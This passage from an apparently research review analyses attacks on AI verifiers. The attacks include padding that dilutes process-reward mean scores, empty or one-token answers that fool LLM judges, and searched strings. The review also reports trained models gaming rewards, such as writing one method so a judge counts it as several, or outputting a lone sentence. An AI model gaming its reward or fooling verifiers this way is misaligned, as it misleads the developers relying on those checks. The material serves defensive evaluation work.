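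Two of the runs also show that similar distances can accompany different mixes of strategies. By the end of training, run 1 had kept 64% of its original distance and run 3 had kept 62%. In run 1, 79% of successful training prompts used a single strategy, hypothetical framing. In run 3, the most common strategy accounted for 32%, and three others accounted for 17% to 30% each. This comparison is only suggestive, because the same embedding model assigned the strategy labels and nobody checked them by hand. The paper notes that reworded versions of one template can escape its check for near-duplicates and that it did not count templates.

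In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) sorted prompts into "species" of compatible texts and bred new prompts mainly within each species. They measured compatibility either by embedding distance or by a language model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They grouped prompts either around a leader or by linking chains of neighbours. On the same 3,139 prompts, the four combinations produced 10, 167, 356 and 463 species.

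The combination that produced ten species grouped prompts by implication and chains, and 80.6% of the prompts it grouped were off topic for their species. Chains can join two unrelated prompts through a series of intermediate ones. In live searches, this combination typically ended with two species, while embedding distance with chains ended with 55. The median score of the 50 best prompts was 0.80 for both. The number of species therefore didn't measure how many kinds of prompt existed or how well the search had done.

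The target's response determined a prompt's score but not its species. An earlier version of the system also used features of the response to form species, but Shelar and Desell removed them to study the effect of text alone. They state that differences in text do not prove that the target behaves differently.

### A comparison with human labels

Researchers need an independent judgement of which texts really differ to find out what a text score measures. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides such a judgement for correct solutions to maths problems, where people can read two solutions and say whether they use the same method. Two solutions count as different if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in the viewpoint they take (such as coordinates or classical geometry).

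Lee and colleagues selected 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions, four for each of 20 problems. For each problem, they aimed for two pairs with the same method and two with different methods. Two people from a group of 17 labelled each pair, and they agreed on 80% of pairs. Lee and colleagues settled the rest. People who guessed at random would agree about half the time, so the labels are informative but far from perfect. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

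The team then compared these labels with two standard scores, overlap of two-word sequences and embedding distance. Both scores overstated some differences and understated others. In one example, solutions A and B both used the discriminant but with different algebra, while solution C used another method but had notation similar to B's. Both scores rated A and B as more different than B and C.

One cause is the material that most correct solutions share, such as the restated problem, routine first steps and the format of the final answer. By the paper's measure, this material made up about 61% of a solution in the typical problem. Both scores were worse at distinguishing methods on problems with more shared material, because a smaller share of the text reveals the method.

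Rewording causes the opposite error. The team rewrote solutions at two levels while keeping the method. Light rewriting changed local wording or notation, for example by moving every term of an equation to one side. Heavier rewriting also changed the presentation, for example by condensing a detailed explanation. Light rewriting alone pushed same-method pairs further apart than the original different-method pairs, and heavier rewriting added little.

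This result means that a small change in wording can affect the scores more than a change of method, so we can't tell from a high score alone which of the two occurred. It doesn't mean that the scores are insensitive to method, because the different-method pairs in this comparison kept their original wording, and rewording them might have pushed them further apart too.

### Ranking sets of solutions

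Eighty human-labelled pairs are too few for a larger experiment, so Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to group solutions by method. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, and with 62 of the 64 labels on which the annotators had agreed. They also restricted the experiment to problems with at least three workable methods, about a third of those they screened.

They then tested five diversity scores on solutions from three language models, measuring how often each score ranked the set with more methods higher when given two sets of four solutions. The scores included self-BLEU, the share of distinct equations, and a newer measure that uses a language model to break each solution into steps before comparing them.

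All five scores did well when one set used a single method and the other used two, but substantially worse on two methods against three and three against four. The pattern held with other embedding models and on harder problems. More elaborate scores were not reliably better. In comparisons of single pairs instead of sets, embedding distance was the weakest measure for all three language models, and the measure based on steps did no better than overlap of two-word sequences.

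Part of this decline comes from averaging over pairs. A set of four solutions contains six pairs. The number of pairs that differ in method is zero if all four solutions use one method, four if they split evenly between two methods, five with three methods, and six with four. Moving from one method to two therefore adds four differing pairs, while each further method adds only one. A score that measured method perfectly would still rank every set correctly, but noise from wording is more likely to change the ranking when sets differ by only one pair.

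The effect is stronger in a large collection. Suppose 99 attacks exploit one weakness and a new attack exploits another. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, now combine the two weaknesses. Even if a score measured the difference within each pair perfectly, its average would barely change, although the number of known weaknesses has doubled. Average distance is therefore a poor way to detect the rare attack that a developer most needs to find.

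### Rewarding diversity during training

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so several training methods add a bonus for diversity. Lee and colleagues tested whether such bonuses preserve different ways of solving a problem or only different wording. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on maths problems for 100 steps, then measured the average number of solution methods among 16 correct answers to the same problem.

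To calculate this average, they drew up to 64 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. If a method accounts for n of M correct solutions, its chance of appearing in a random 16 is

1 − C(M − n, 16) / C(M, 16),

where C(M, 16) is the number of ways to choose 16 items from M. Adding these chances over all methods gives the expected number. A method used in only one of 64 solutions contributes 0.25. The measure can therefore fall because some methods have become rare, even if none has disappeared.

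Before training, the model used 2.302 methods per 16 correct solutions. Ordinary training reduced this to 1.786, and training with a bonus for textual diversity, measured by BLEU, reduced it further, to 1.519. Two other bonuses did slightly better than ordinary training but still left the model well below its starting level. It used 1.853 methods when rewarded for embedding diversity and 1.884 when rewarded for equations that other solutions lacked.

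The differences between the training methods are much less certain than the overall drop. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, regroup the solutions from the original runs.

| Training | Original run, GPT-5.2 judge | Average of three seeds, GPT-5.2 judge | Original run, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | – | 2.129 |
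| Ordinary | 1.786 | 1.707 | 1.791 |
| Bonus for textual diversity | 1.519 | 1.613 | 1.756 |
| Bonus for embedding diversity | 1.853 | 1.690 | 1.766 |
| Bonus for distinct equations | 1.884 | 1.753 | 1.712 |

The standard deviation across seeds was between 0.09 and 0.14, larger than most gaps between the trained models. With the Claude judge, the large gap between ordinary training and the textual bonus nearly vanished, and the equation bonus moved from best to worst. Results were more consistent for a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Its number of methods fell from 1.956 to 1.761 with ordinary training and to between 1.508 and 1.573 with each of the three bonuses. There is strong evidence that these bonuses fail to preserve the original range of methods, but weaker evidence that a textual bonus narrows it more than ordinary training does, especially for the smaller model.

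The textual bonus did raise the score it rewarded. Lee and colleagues examined where the increase came from by splitting the average distance between solutions into two parts:

average distance = a × (distance within a method) + (1 − a) × (distance between methods),

where a is the share of pairs that use the same method. The average can rise because solutions with the same method become more varied, because different methods move further apart, or because the share of different-method pairs grows. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the increase came from greater variation within the same method. The model had mostly learned to write the same solution in more ways. The equation bonus produced a similar pattern, with more varied equations among solutions that shared a method.

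In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues found that covering more methods improved accuracy. They compared sets with equal numbers of solutions that covered one, two or four methods. When the instruction-trained version of the 3-billion-parameter model chose its answer by majority vote among 16 solutions, its accuracy was 58.1% with one method and 64.9% with four.

### Using a judge's rating as the reward

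If text scores reward the wrong thing, one alternative is to reward different methods directly. Lee and colleagues tried this by having a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model group the correct solutions by method during training. Solutions in smaller groups earned larger bonuses. In one version, each solution in a group of n earned a bonus of 1/√n, so eight correct solutions would earn a total of about 2.8 if the model put them all in one group, but 8 if it put each in its own.

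Training with the bonus led to fewer methods than ordinary training. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, counted between 1.426 and 1.499 methods for three versions of the bonus, compared with 1.786 for ordinary training. The Qwen judge, whose groups supplied the reward, counted 1.657 to 1.786 for the same bonus-trained models. Before training, GPT-5.2 counted more methods than Qwen in the model's solutions (2.302 against 2.031), but after training with the bonus it counted fewer.

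In the version with the 1/√n bonus, the count fell by 18% according to Qwen but by 38% according to GPT-5.2. The policy probably learned to write solutions that used the same method but that Qwen would put in different groups. Those solutions were in effect attacks on a verifier meant to measure diversity. The experiment shows why a judge that agrees well with people on ordinary solutions can be unreliable as a reward, but it covered only one size of model, so it does not show that every judge would fail this way.

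The same risk applies to automated red teaming. Wang and colleagues use one classifier, Llama Guard 3, to estimate the harm category and harmfulness of a response, both when rewarding the attackers and in the final evaluation. Their attackers could have learned to find prompts and responses that this classifier places in more categories than another classifier would. Evaluating with a second classifier that was not used in training would help show how much of the 97% to 99% coverage is real.

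### From solutions to attacks

The effect of rewording should carry over to attacks on verifiers, because the scores are the same and depend only on the text. The problem of shared material may be worse for attacks, since many are small edits to long solutions.

These errors may be much larger or smaller for attacks. Some weaknesses involve features of the text, such as length or formatting, and a text score might detect those more easily than it detects a mathematical method. Embedding distance, for example, varies with length. Attacks on other weaknesses may have nothing in common that a reader would recognise, and a text score could do worse on those than it did in maths.

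Human labels are also harder to obtain for attacks. Annotators can compare two solutions by reading them, because a solution shows its method. If they all agree that two attacks are similar, that might only mean the attacks look alike to people. Labels based on fix transfer would be a better standard. The experiments described here include repairs against whole collections of prompts, but none tests whether repairing a model against one cell or species also protects it against the others. Nobody has repeated the ranking test of Lee and colleagues with attacks grouped by weakness either, so the error rate of text scores on attacks is unknown.

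## Step-scoring maths verifiers: what a filled grid of attacks shows

With maths verifiers, we can often work out why an attack succeeded, because a program can check whether a solution's final answer is right and the rule that combines step scores is simple arithmetic. Shihab and Afrin searched for edits that turn a correct solution into a wrong one while raising its score. They counted successes by grid cell, much as the red-teaming systems did, but also ran controls that suggest what many of the cells have in common.

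They took correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Alibaba. Its step scores are probabilities of being correct. Let S be the score of the whole solution, which in the main experiments is the mean of the step scores. If the original answer was right and the edited answer is wrong, the gain of an edit is

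gain = max(0, S(edited solution) − S(original solution)).

Otherwise the gain is zero. An edit succeeds if its gain is positive, so the wrong solution has to score higher, by any amount, than the correct one it came from.

### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

The grid has five types of edit, each at five sizes.

| Edit type | What it does | What its size measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | Puts in a plausible wrong answer and adds an unjustified conclusion | Amount of concluding text |
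| Verification padding | Adds fluent checks or restatements around the wrong answer | Number of added checks |
| Authoritative wrapper | Surrounds the wrong answer with formal mathematical language | Density of that language |
| Nearby overwrite | Changes the final number to a nearby wrong one | Size of the change |
| Repeated assertion | Restates the wrong answer several times | Number of repetitions |

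For each solution, a MAP-Elites search tried 45 edits. It started with one edit of each type, then made 40 more by changing an earlier edit's type or shifting its size by one level.

A cell counts as visited once the search has scored a valid edit in it, and as exploited once the search has found a successful attack there. It counts as repaired only if, after retraining, there is a valid upper limit on the gain of every possible attack in the cell. Only repaired cells support a claim of robustness, because a search can miss attacks. Shihab and Afrin do not claim that any cell is repaired. They attacked the retrained verifier again from scratch, but that search could also have missed attacks.

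A count of zero exploited cells can also come from a faulty measurement. When the researchers tried to test another verifier, Skywork-o1, they found no gain anywhere because their software had failed to read the model's scores and returned zero every time. The result looked the same as perfect robustness, but they noticed the error and discarded the run.

In the main run on the Qwen verifier, 107 of 120 sampled solutions passed the answer check, and the search tried 4,815 edits on them. Of these edits, 44 succeeded, falling in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest gain was 0.294. Eighteen of the 107 problems had at least one success, but only nine had a gain above 0.05 and three had one above 0.2.

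Ten cells is a lower limit, because random edits and a plain run through the whole grid each found successful attacks in 12 cells with the same budget. With 45 tries per solution and only 25 cells, a more sophisticated search has little to add.

### How padding raises an average

Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an attacker adds m steps with an average score of u. The original scores sum to kr and the added ones to mu, so the new mean is (kr + mu) / (k + m). Subtracting r gives

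change in mean = m / (k + m) × (u − r).

Adding steps raises the mean whenever the new steps score above the existing average, even if they contribute nothing to the solution. For example, four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.70. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.825 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Added steps can't raise the minimum as long as the original steps keep their scores.

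To count as a success in this study, an attack also has to make up for the score lost to the wrong answer. Suppose the 0.2 is the score of a wrong final step that replaced a correct step scoring 0.9. The original solution then had a mean of 0.875, so four added steps are not enough. It takes ten, which bring the mean to about 0.879. A verifier that gives wrong steps low scores therefore increases the number of steps an attacker has to add, but it can't prevent padding from working if it averages the step scores.

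Scores cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.294 means the verifier scored the correct original at about 0.71 or less. The largest gains therefore require the verifier to underrate a correct solution as well as overrate the edited one.

Whether added steps score above the average depends on the verifier. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) padded solutions with redundant restatements and checks, without changing the final answer, and tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions. On the Qwen verifier, padding raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. Padding was a much weaker attack on Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model. It raised the score by more than 10% for only 22.4% of solutions, and the average score fell slightly because the inserted steps tended to score a little lower than the rest.

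### Which edits filled the ten cells

A control experiment led Shihab and Afrin to drop their initial view that an edit needed deceptive justification to work. They kept the search and its budget the same and replaced the five deceptive edit types with five mechanical ones. Three of these only corrupted the solution, by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two padded it with contentless filler or a restatement of the goal. All five also added 2 to the final number to make the answer wrong.

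The control produced 47 successes, all from the two padding edits. The three corruption edits never raised the score. Padding can therefore fool this verifier without persuasive wording when the score is a mean. The control tested only three simple kinds of corruption, none of them tuned against the verifier by a search, so corruption alone might still work.

The paper and its appendices do not list which of the original edit types filled the ten cells. Each type has only five cells, so at least two types must have worked. Most of the strongest attacks in a smaller first run were verification padding. A later search for attacks to use in repairs found 20, all verification padding.

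Different edit types can exploit the same weakness. Every type except nearby overwrite adds text to the solution. If the added text forms new high-scoring steps, the formula above applies whether the text consists of checks, formal language or repeated assertions. The attacks in up to 20 of the 25 cells could therefore all exploit a scoring rule that lets high-scoring steps dilute the effect of low-scoring ones.

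Added text might also raise scores because verifiers favour longer steps. *CoLD* (2025) compared reasoning steps with longer versions that had the same meaning, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. An edit that lengthened an existing step could exploit this bias, which is in the model rather than the scoring rule. The bias is probably not the main explanation here, because Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that wordier solutions changed the Qwen verifier's score by only −0.01 on average. However, they scored each solution by its lowest step score, so they could have missed a bias in the other steps. The individual step scores would distinguish dilution from length bias, because dilution adds new high scores while length bias raises existing ones.

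The best evidence that the ten cells share a weakness comes from changing the scoring rule. When Shihab and Afrin repeated the search using the lowest step score instead of the mean, the number of successes fell from 44 to one. The change is a repair aimed at dilution, but this was not a proper fix-transfer test because they ran a new search under the new rule and did not report how the original 44 attacks scored. They also did not check how well the minimum ranks ordinary solutions. Under a minimum, one mistakenly low step score can give a correct solution a low overall score, so the rule might be stopping attacks partly by being strict.

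The one remaining success probably exploits a different weakness. Adding steps can't raise the minimum score, so the edit must have raised the score of the lowest step, either by rewriting it or by changing the text before it. Such attacks were more common on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, where the search found 41 successes under the mean and 19 under the minimum. The largest gain there was 0.232 under the mean but only 0.020 under the minimum. Successes in two grids with the same cell labels can therefore reflect different weaknesses if the grids use different scoring rules.

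### Weaknesses outside the grid

The developers of the Qwen verifier do not recommend averaging its step scores. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) multiply the scores instead. They consider a product or a minimum suitable when each score is the probability that a step is correct. Multiplication penalises padding, because every added step with a score below 1 lowers the result. In the worked example, the product falls from 0.130 to 0.106. The 44 successes therefore show a weakness in using this model with the mean, which a developer could avoid by following the makers' advice.

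Some developers do use average step scores, though, and models have learned to exploit them during training, without a grid of edits. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with step scores as the reward. When the reward was the mean score, it approached its maximum, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Accuracy improved when the minimum score was used instead. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of one reward, and models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps.

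Scoring a solution by its lowest step score has weaknesses of its own. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on competition problems, using the Qwen verifier's lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it. The sentence contained no error, so the verifier scored it highly. Every cell in the grid holds edits to a complete solution, so even a full grid would not have included this attack.

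The same team had also tried to raise the Qwen verifier's score by inserting tokens chosen by an optimiser, but the attempt failed. The verifier would have seemed robust from that search alone. When the team removed the question and left only the solution, the verifier's score fell by just 0.07 on average, which suggests another weakness. A verifier whose score barely changes when the question is missing may also accept a sound solution to the wrong problem.

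The ten exploited cells may therefore contain little more than one weakness, while the verifier has others that lie outside the grid altogether.

### Why covering 96% of cells guarantees little

Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing most of the cells need not proportionally reduce the gain from the worst remaining attack. Suppose every cell contains an attack with the same gain, and a perfect repair removes the attacks from all cells except one. The worst remaining gain is then as large as before, however many cells the grid has.

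The share of repaired cells does limit the average. Let ρ be that share and ε an upper limit on the gain in those cells after the repair. Let V be the largest gain in the other cells before the repair, plus the largest increase that retraining caused in any of them. Then

worst gain ≤ max(ε, V), and

average gain over all cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)V.

The share ρ appears only in the second formula.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known gains, scaled so that the largest was 1. A search explored the grid, and a simulated repair then reduced the gain to 0.017 in every cell the search had reached. The last column below shows what the largest gain would have been if it had shrunk in proportion to the number of cells not reached.

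| Evaluations | Cells repaired | Worst remaining gain | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, about 23 cells remained, and the worst of them still had 0.616 of the original maximum. The average gain over the whole grid was at most 0.041, but this isn't reassuring, because a policy in training moves towards whatever earns the most reward instead of landing in cells at random. The numbers depend on how the researchers built the artificial grid, and the repair was perfect by design, so the table demonstrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence of how real verifiers behave.

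A guarantee about the worst attack has to take account of how far untested attacks lie from tested ones. Suppose we have a way to measure the distance between any two attacks, and the gain changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible attack to its nearest tested one. If no tested attack has a gain above ε after the repair, then

worst gain ≤ ε + L × r.

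This is because every possible attack is within distance r of a tested one. The tested attack's gain is at most ε, and the gain can grow by at most L × r between the two.

Each of these quantities is hard to obtain. The distance must reflect the maths problem as well as the edit, because the same edit can succeed on one problem and fail on another. L must hold for attacks that nobody has tried, and calculating r requires a description of every possible attack. Shihab and Afrin used rough substitutes in the formula. They set L to 0.46, the highest rate of change they had observed, assumed that repair would reduce ε to 0.02, and measured distance between cells instead of between complete attacks. Changing the edit type counted as a distance of 1, as did moving from the smallest size to the largest. When they tested the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells, r stayed at 1 and the limit at 0.48, well above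 the largest gain they had found. The limit fell to 0.02 only when they included all 25 cells. They stress that neither limit is a real guarantee, partly because the highest observed rate may be lower than the true rate.

A distance based on wording would not help much. If two attacks with nearly the same text can receive very different scores, L becomes so large that the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The formula is useful only with a distance that puts attacks close together when the verifier reacts to them similarly, and building such a distance requires much of the knowledge about weaknesses that developers lack.

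### A full grid with tiny gains

Shihab and Afrin ran the same search on a process reward model from RLHFlow, an open-source project. The search produced 645 successes under the mean and filled every cell, but the largest gain was 0.005. That is about a sixtieth of Qwen's largest gain, and a threshold of 0.01 would empty the grid. Counting filled cells would still make this verifier look two and a half times as vulnerable as Qwen's.

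Small gains do not prove that a verifier is robust. A verifier that gave every solution the same score would be useless, yet no attack on it would succeed under this definition. In *EST-PRM*, an RLHFlow model's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the correctness of solutions, compared with 0.43 for the Qwen verifier. Zhang and colleagues found that two RLHFlow models located the first error in 24% and 34% of flawed GSM8K solutions, while Qwen's located it in 72%. A fairer comparison would divide each gain by the verifier's usual difference in score between right and wrong solutions. If that difference were 0.005, a gain of 0.005 would be serious.

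The researchers also tested each verifier's successful attacks on the other. All of the attacks on Qwen raised the RLHFlow score, and 93% of the attacks on RLHFlow raised the Qwen score. The 93% figure is hard to reconcile with the search results. It would mean that about 600 of the 645 successful attacks on RLHFlow also raised the Qwen score, but a search of the same size on Qwen found only 44 successes. The test may have used only a selection of the attacks. Success on both verifiers is also weak evidence of a shared weakness, because almost any edit might raise the RLHFlow score by a tiny amount.

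### Repairs from diverse and ordinary attack sets

Shihab and Afrin then retrained the Qwen verifier on attacks that had fooled it. One term in the training loss penalised the verifier whenever an attack scored less than 0.10 below the correct solution it came from. A second term kept scores on ordinary solutions close to their original values. They collected the training attacks on 53 problems. To test the repair, they searched for new attacks on another 54 problems before and after retraining.

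They also compared training attacks from the MAP-Elites archive, which keeps the best attack in each cell, with attacks from random edits, a run through the whole grid, and a search for the strongest attacks regardless of cell. As a further control, they retrained one copy of the verifier only on ordinary solutions. The ranges cover repeated training runs.

| Training attacks | Test problems with a success (of 54) | Average gain |
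|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2–4 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Random edits | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Whole grid | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest only | 2 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary solutions only | 8 | 0.021 |

Retraining on ordinary solutions made no difference, so the improvement came from the attacks. After the repairs, the verifier ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably. It gave higher scores to both, so the improvement didn't come from scoring everything lower, but the higher scores were less accurate as probabilities.

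The repair was only partial. With the archive's attacks, the largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so more than half of it remained. This result is more reliable than the one for an earlier repair, where successes fell from 44 to one, because the earlier comparison did not match the problems in the two searches.

The diverse archive did slightly worse on average than the other sets, even though it supplied 20 attacks and the others only 13. This is reasonable evidence that, on a grid this small, a quality-diversity search is not worth the effort as a way to generate training attacks.

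The comparison is much weaker evidence on whether covering different weaknesses helps. All 20 attacks from the archive were verification padding, so they differed in size and in the underlying maths problem but probably exploited one weakness. The other sets came from the same grid, where padding was the attack most likely to succeed. If every set covers the same weakness, the verifier can learn roughly the same thing from each, and the comparison can't show whether covering several weaknesses would have worked better.

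Shihab and Afrin planned to test whether a repair carries over to a new type of edit. They held one type back from training, but every attack they had collected was of that type, so they had none left to train on. They also tested the repaired verifier on padding with new wording. Before the repair, the reworded attacks had worked on only 2 of the 54 problems, compared with 8 for the original wording, so the repair had few successful attacks to stop. Wording can evidently affect how well an attack works even when it exploits the same weakness.

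The results on the test problems do give one hint that the repair transfers between edit types. Before the repair, the search had found successful attacks on these problems in about ten cells, which again requires at least two types. Training on verification padding alone cut the number of vulnerable problems by at least half, so it may have stopped attacks of other types too, as we would expect if they all rely on dilution. This is a guess, because the paper does not break the results down by edit type.

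## Answer-checking judges that accept empty or meaningless answers

Process reward models have to assess a solution without seeing the correct answer, which may be why one gave high scores to a lone introductory sentence. A judge with a reference answer has an easier task, because it only needs to check whether the response gives the same answer. It should therefore always reject a response that contains no answer.

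After one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that many judges approve empty or meaningless answers, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 new questions, it wrote the same short opening phrase and then stopped 94% of the time. The judge approved about 90% of its responses.

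### Ten answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten fixed responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, two were stock phrases that introduce reasoning, and four were the word for "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH (harder school problems), AIME (an American competition for strong high-school students) and two general collections, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning.

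| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised for maths) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The ten responses have similar effects on some judges and very different effects on others. Each fooled Qwen2.5-72B on 77% to 91% of GSM8K questions. General-Verifier accepted the blank on 53% of GSM8K questions and one of the two stock phrases on 38%, but none of the other eight responses on more than 1%. Grouping the responses by their effect on General-Verifier would therefore put the blank with that stock phrase, although the blank looks more like the punctuation and the phrase more like the other stock phrase.

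GPT-4o also accepted similar responses at very different rates. It accepted one punctuation mark as a correct answer to 24% of GSM8K questions and another to 0.3%. It accepted the English word "solution" for 40% of questions and the Japanese equivalent for 0.5%. These rates don't show which questions each response succeeded on, so two responses with the same rate could succeed on different questions.

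### Do judges solve the question themselves?

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question, compare their own solution with the reference answer, and approve if the two match, whatever the response contains. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. Self-solving might also explain why false-positive rates among Qwen judges were low for the smallest model, higher at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, low again at 7 to 14 billion, and high at 32 and 72 billion.

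If self-solving is the explanation, removing the question from the prompt should stop the attacks, because the judge would have nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Self-solving can't explain approvals given without a question, so something else must cause most of the NaturalReasoning failures.

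Zhao and colleagues recommend not showing the judge the question when it checks maths answers. They do not report how often the judge accepts correct answers without the question, so part of the improvement could come from the judge being stricter. For open-ended questions, they warn that the judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

To see whether reasoning protects a judge, they also asked four judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The results provide a further test of whether judges solve the question themselves. A judge that does so should accept empty answers mostly on questions it can solve, so its false-positive rate should fall as the questions get harder. The table shows average false-positive rates for the ten responses, with the collections in order of difficulty.

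| Judge | Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verdict only | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning first | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Verdict only | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reasoning first | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Verdict only | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reasoning first | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Verdict only | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
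| Llama-3-70B | Reasoning first | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

When allowed to reason, all four judges follow the predicted pattern. The most striking case is Qwen2.5-7B, which rejected most empty answers to GSM8K questions when it had to judge without reasoning, but no longer did so once it could work out the solutions.

The Llama judges do not follow the pattern when they judge without reasoning. Llama-3-8B approved empty answers to 82% of AIME problems, and a model of that size can rarely solve such a problem, especially in the single step before its first word. It may have treated the reference answer as the response, or it may tend to say "yes" when the response contains nothing to check. Removing the question could help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues tried that only on Qwen judges.

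Two other papers support parts of the self-solving account. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow the replacement. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own knowledge. Judges therefore do use their own knowledge when grading, although they neglected the reference in that experiment and neglect the response here. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports a General-Verifier error closer to Zhao's account. When a response broke off before giving an answer, the judge wrote an answer into its own explanation and then approved the response.

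A blank response can therefore exploit different weaknesses in different judges, and even in the same judge under different prompts. Self-solving is a plausible explanation for why Llama-3-8B accepts a blank response when it reasons before judging, but a poor explanation when it doesn't reason first.

### A repair that carried over from sentences to punctuation

To repair a judge, Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled that sentence an incorrect answer. These sentences typically restate the task and say what needs to be found. Zhao and colleagues then trained two Qwen models, called Master-RM, on all 180,000 examples. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training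 data.

The ten responses fooled the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge 0.1% of the time on average, and the larger one 0.8%. The training examples were full sentences about particular problems, but the repair also worked against punctuation and single words in four languages. By the fix-transfer test, the ten responses seem to exploit the same weakness, perhaps that the judge doesn't check whether a response contains an answer.

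However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary training data. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and never saw the 20,000 openings, had an average rate of only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The openings therefore account only for the drop from 1.1% to 0.1%. The clearest evidence that they helped comes from NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM still accepted the blank on 11.5% of questions and one punctuation mark on 11.0%. For the smaller Master-RM, these rates were 0.1% and 2.9%.

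General strictness probably doesn't explain the drop. On 500 ordinary responses, the smaller Master-RM agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90 against 0.91. On two public tests of judges, it was half a point less accurate than Multi-sub RM on the easier test and about two points more accurate on the harder one. However, the comparison includes only one trained judge of each kind.

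### Hundreds of strings from an automated search

Li and colleagues automated the search for such responses with a program that finds strings of up to seven tokens that a language model might plausibly write in the answer slot and that change a judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". They tested six general-purpose models as judges and measured the share of questions on which at least one string succeeded. When the string was the whole response, this share exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set.

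If a question counts as a success when any one string works on it, the success rate rises with the number of strings, even if most of them do the same thing. On MATH questions with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the best single string worked on 32.7% of questions, the best ten together on 61.5%, the best 70 on 71.0%, and all 936 on 99.85%. Ten strings that each worked as often as the best one, independently of one another, would together work on about 98% of questions. The best ten fell well short of that because the strongest strings mostly succeed on the same questions. These strings may exploit the same weakness in the judge, or those questions may be hard to judge.

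The search can also count correct verdicts as successful attacks. When Li and colleagues ran it directly on Omni-Judge, it returned 526 strings, but 491 of them contained the correct answer to one of the test questions, which the judge was right to accept. The other 35 each worked on only one question.

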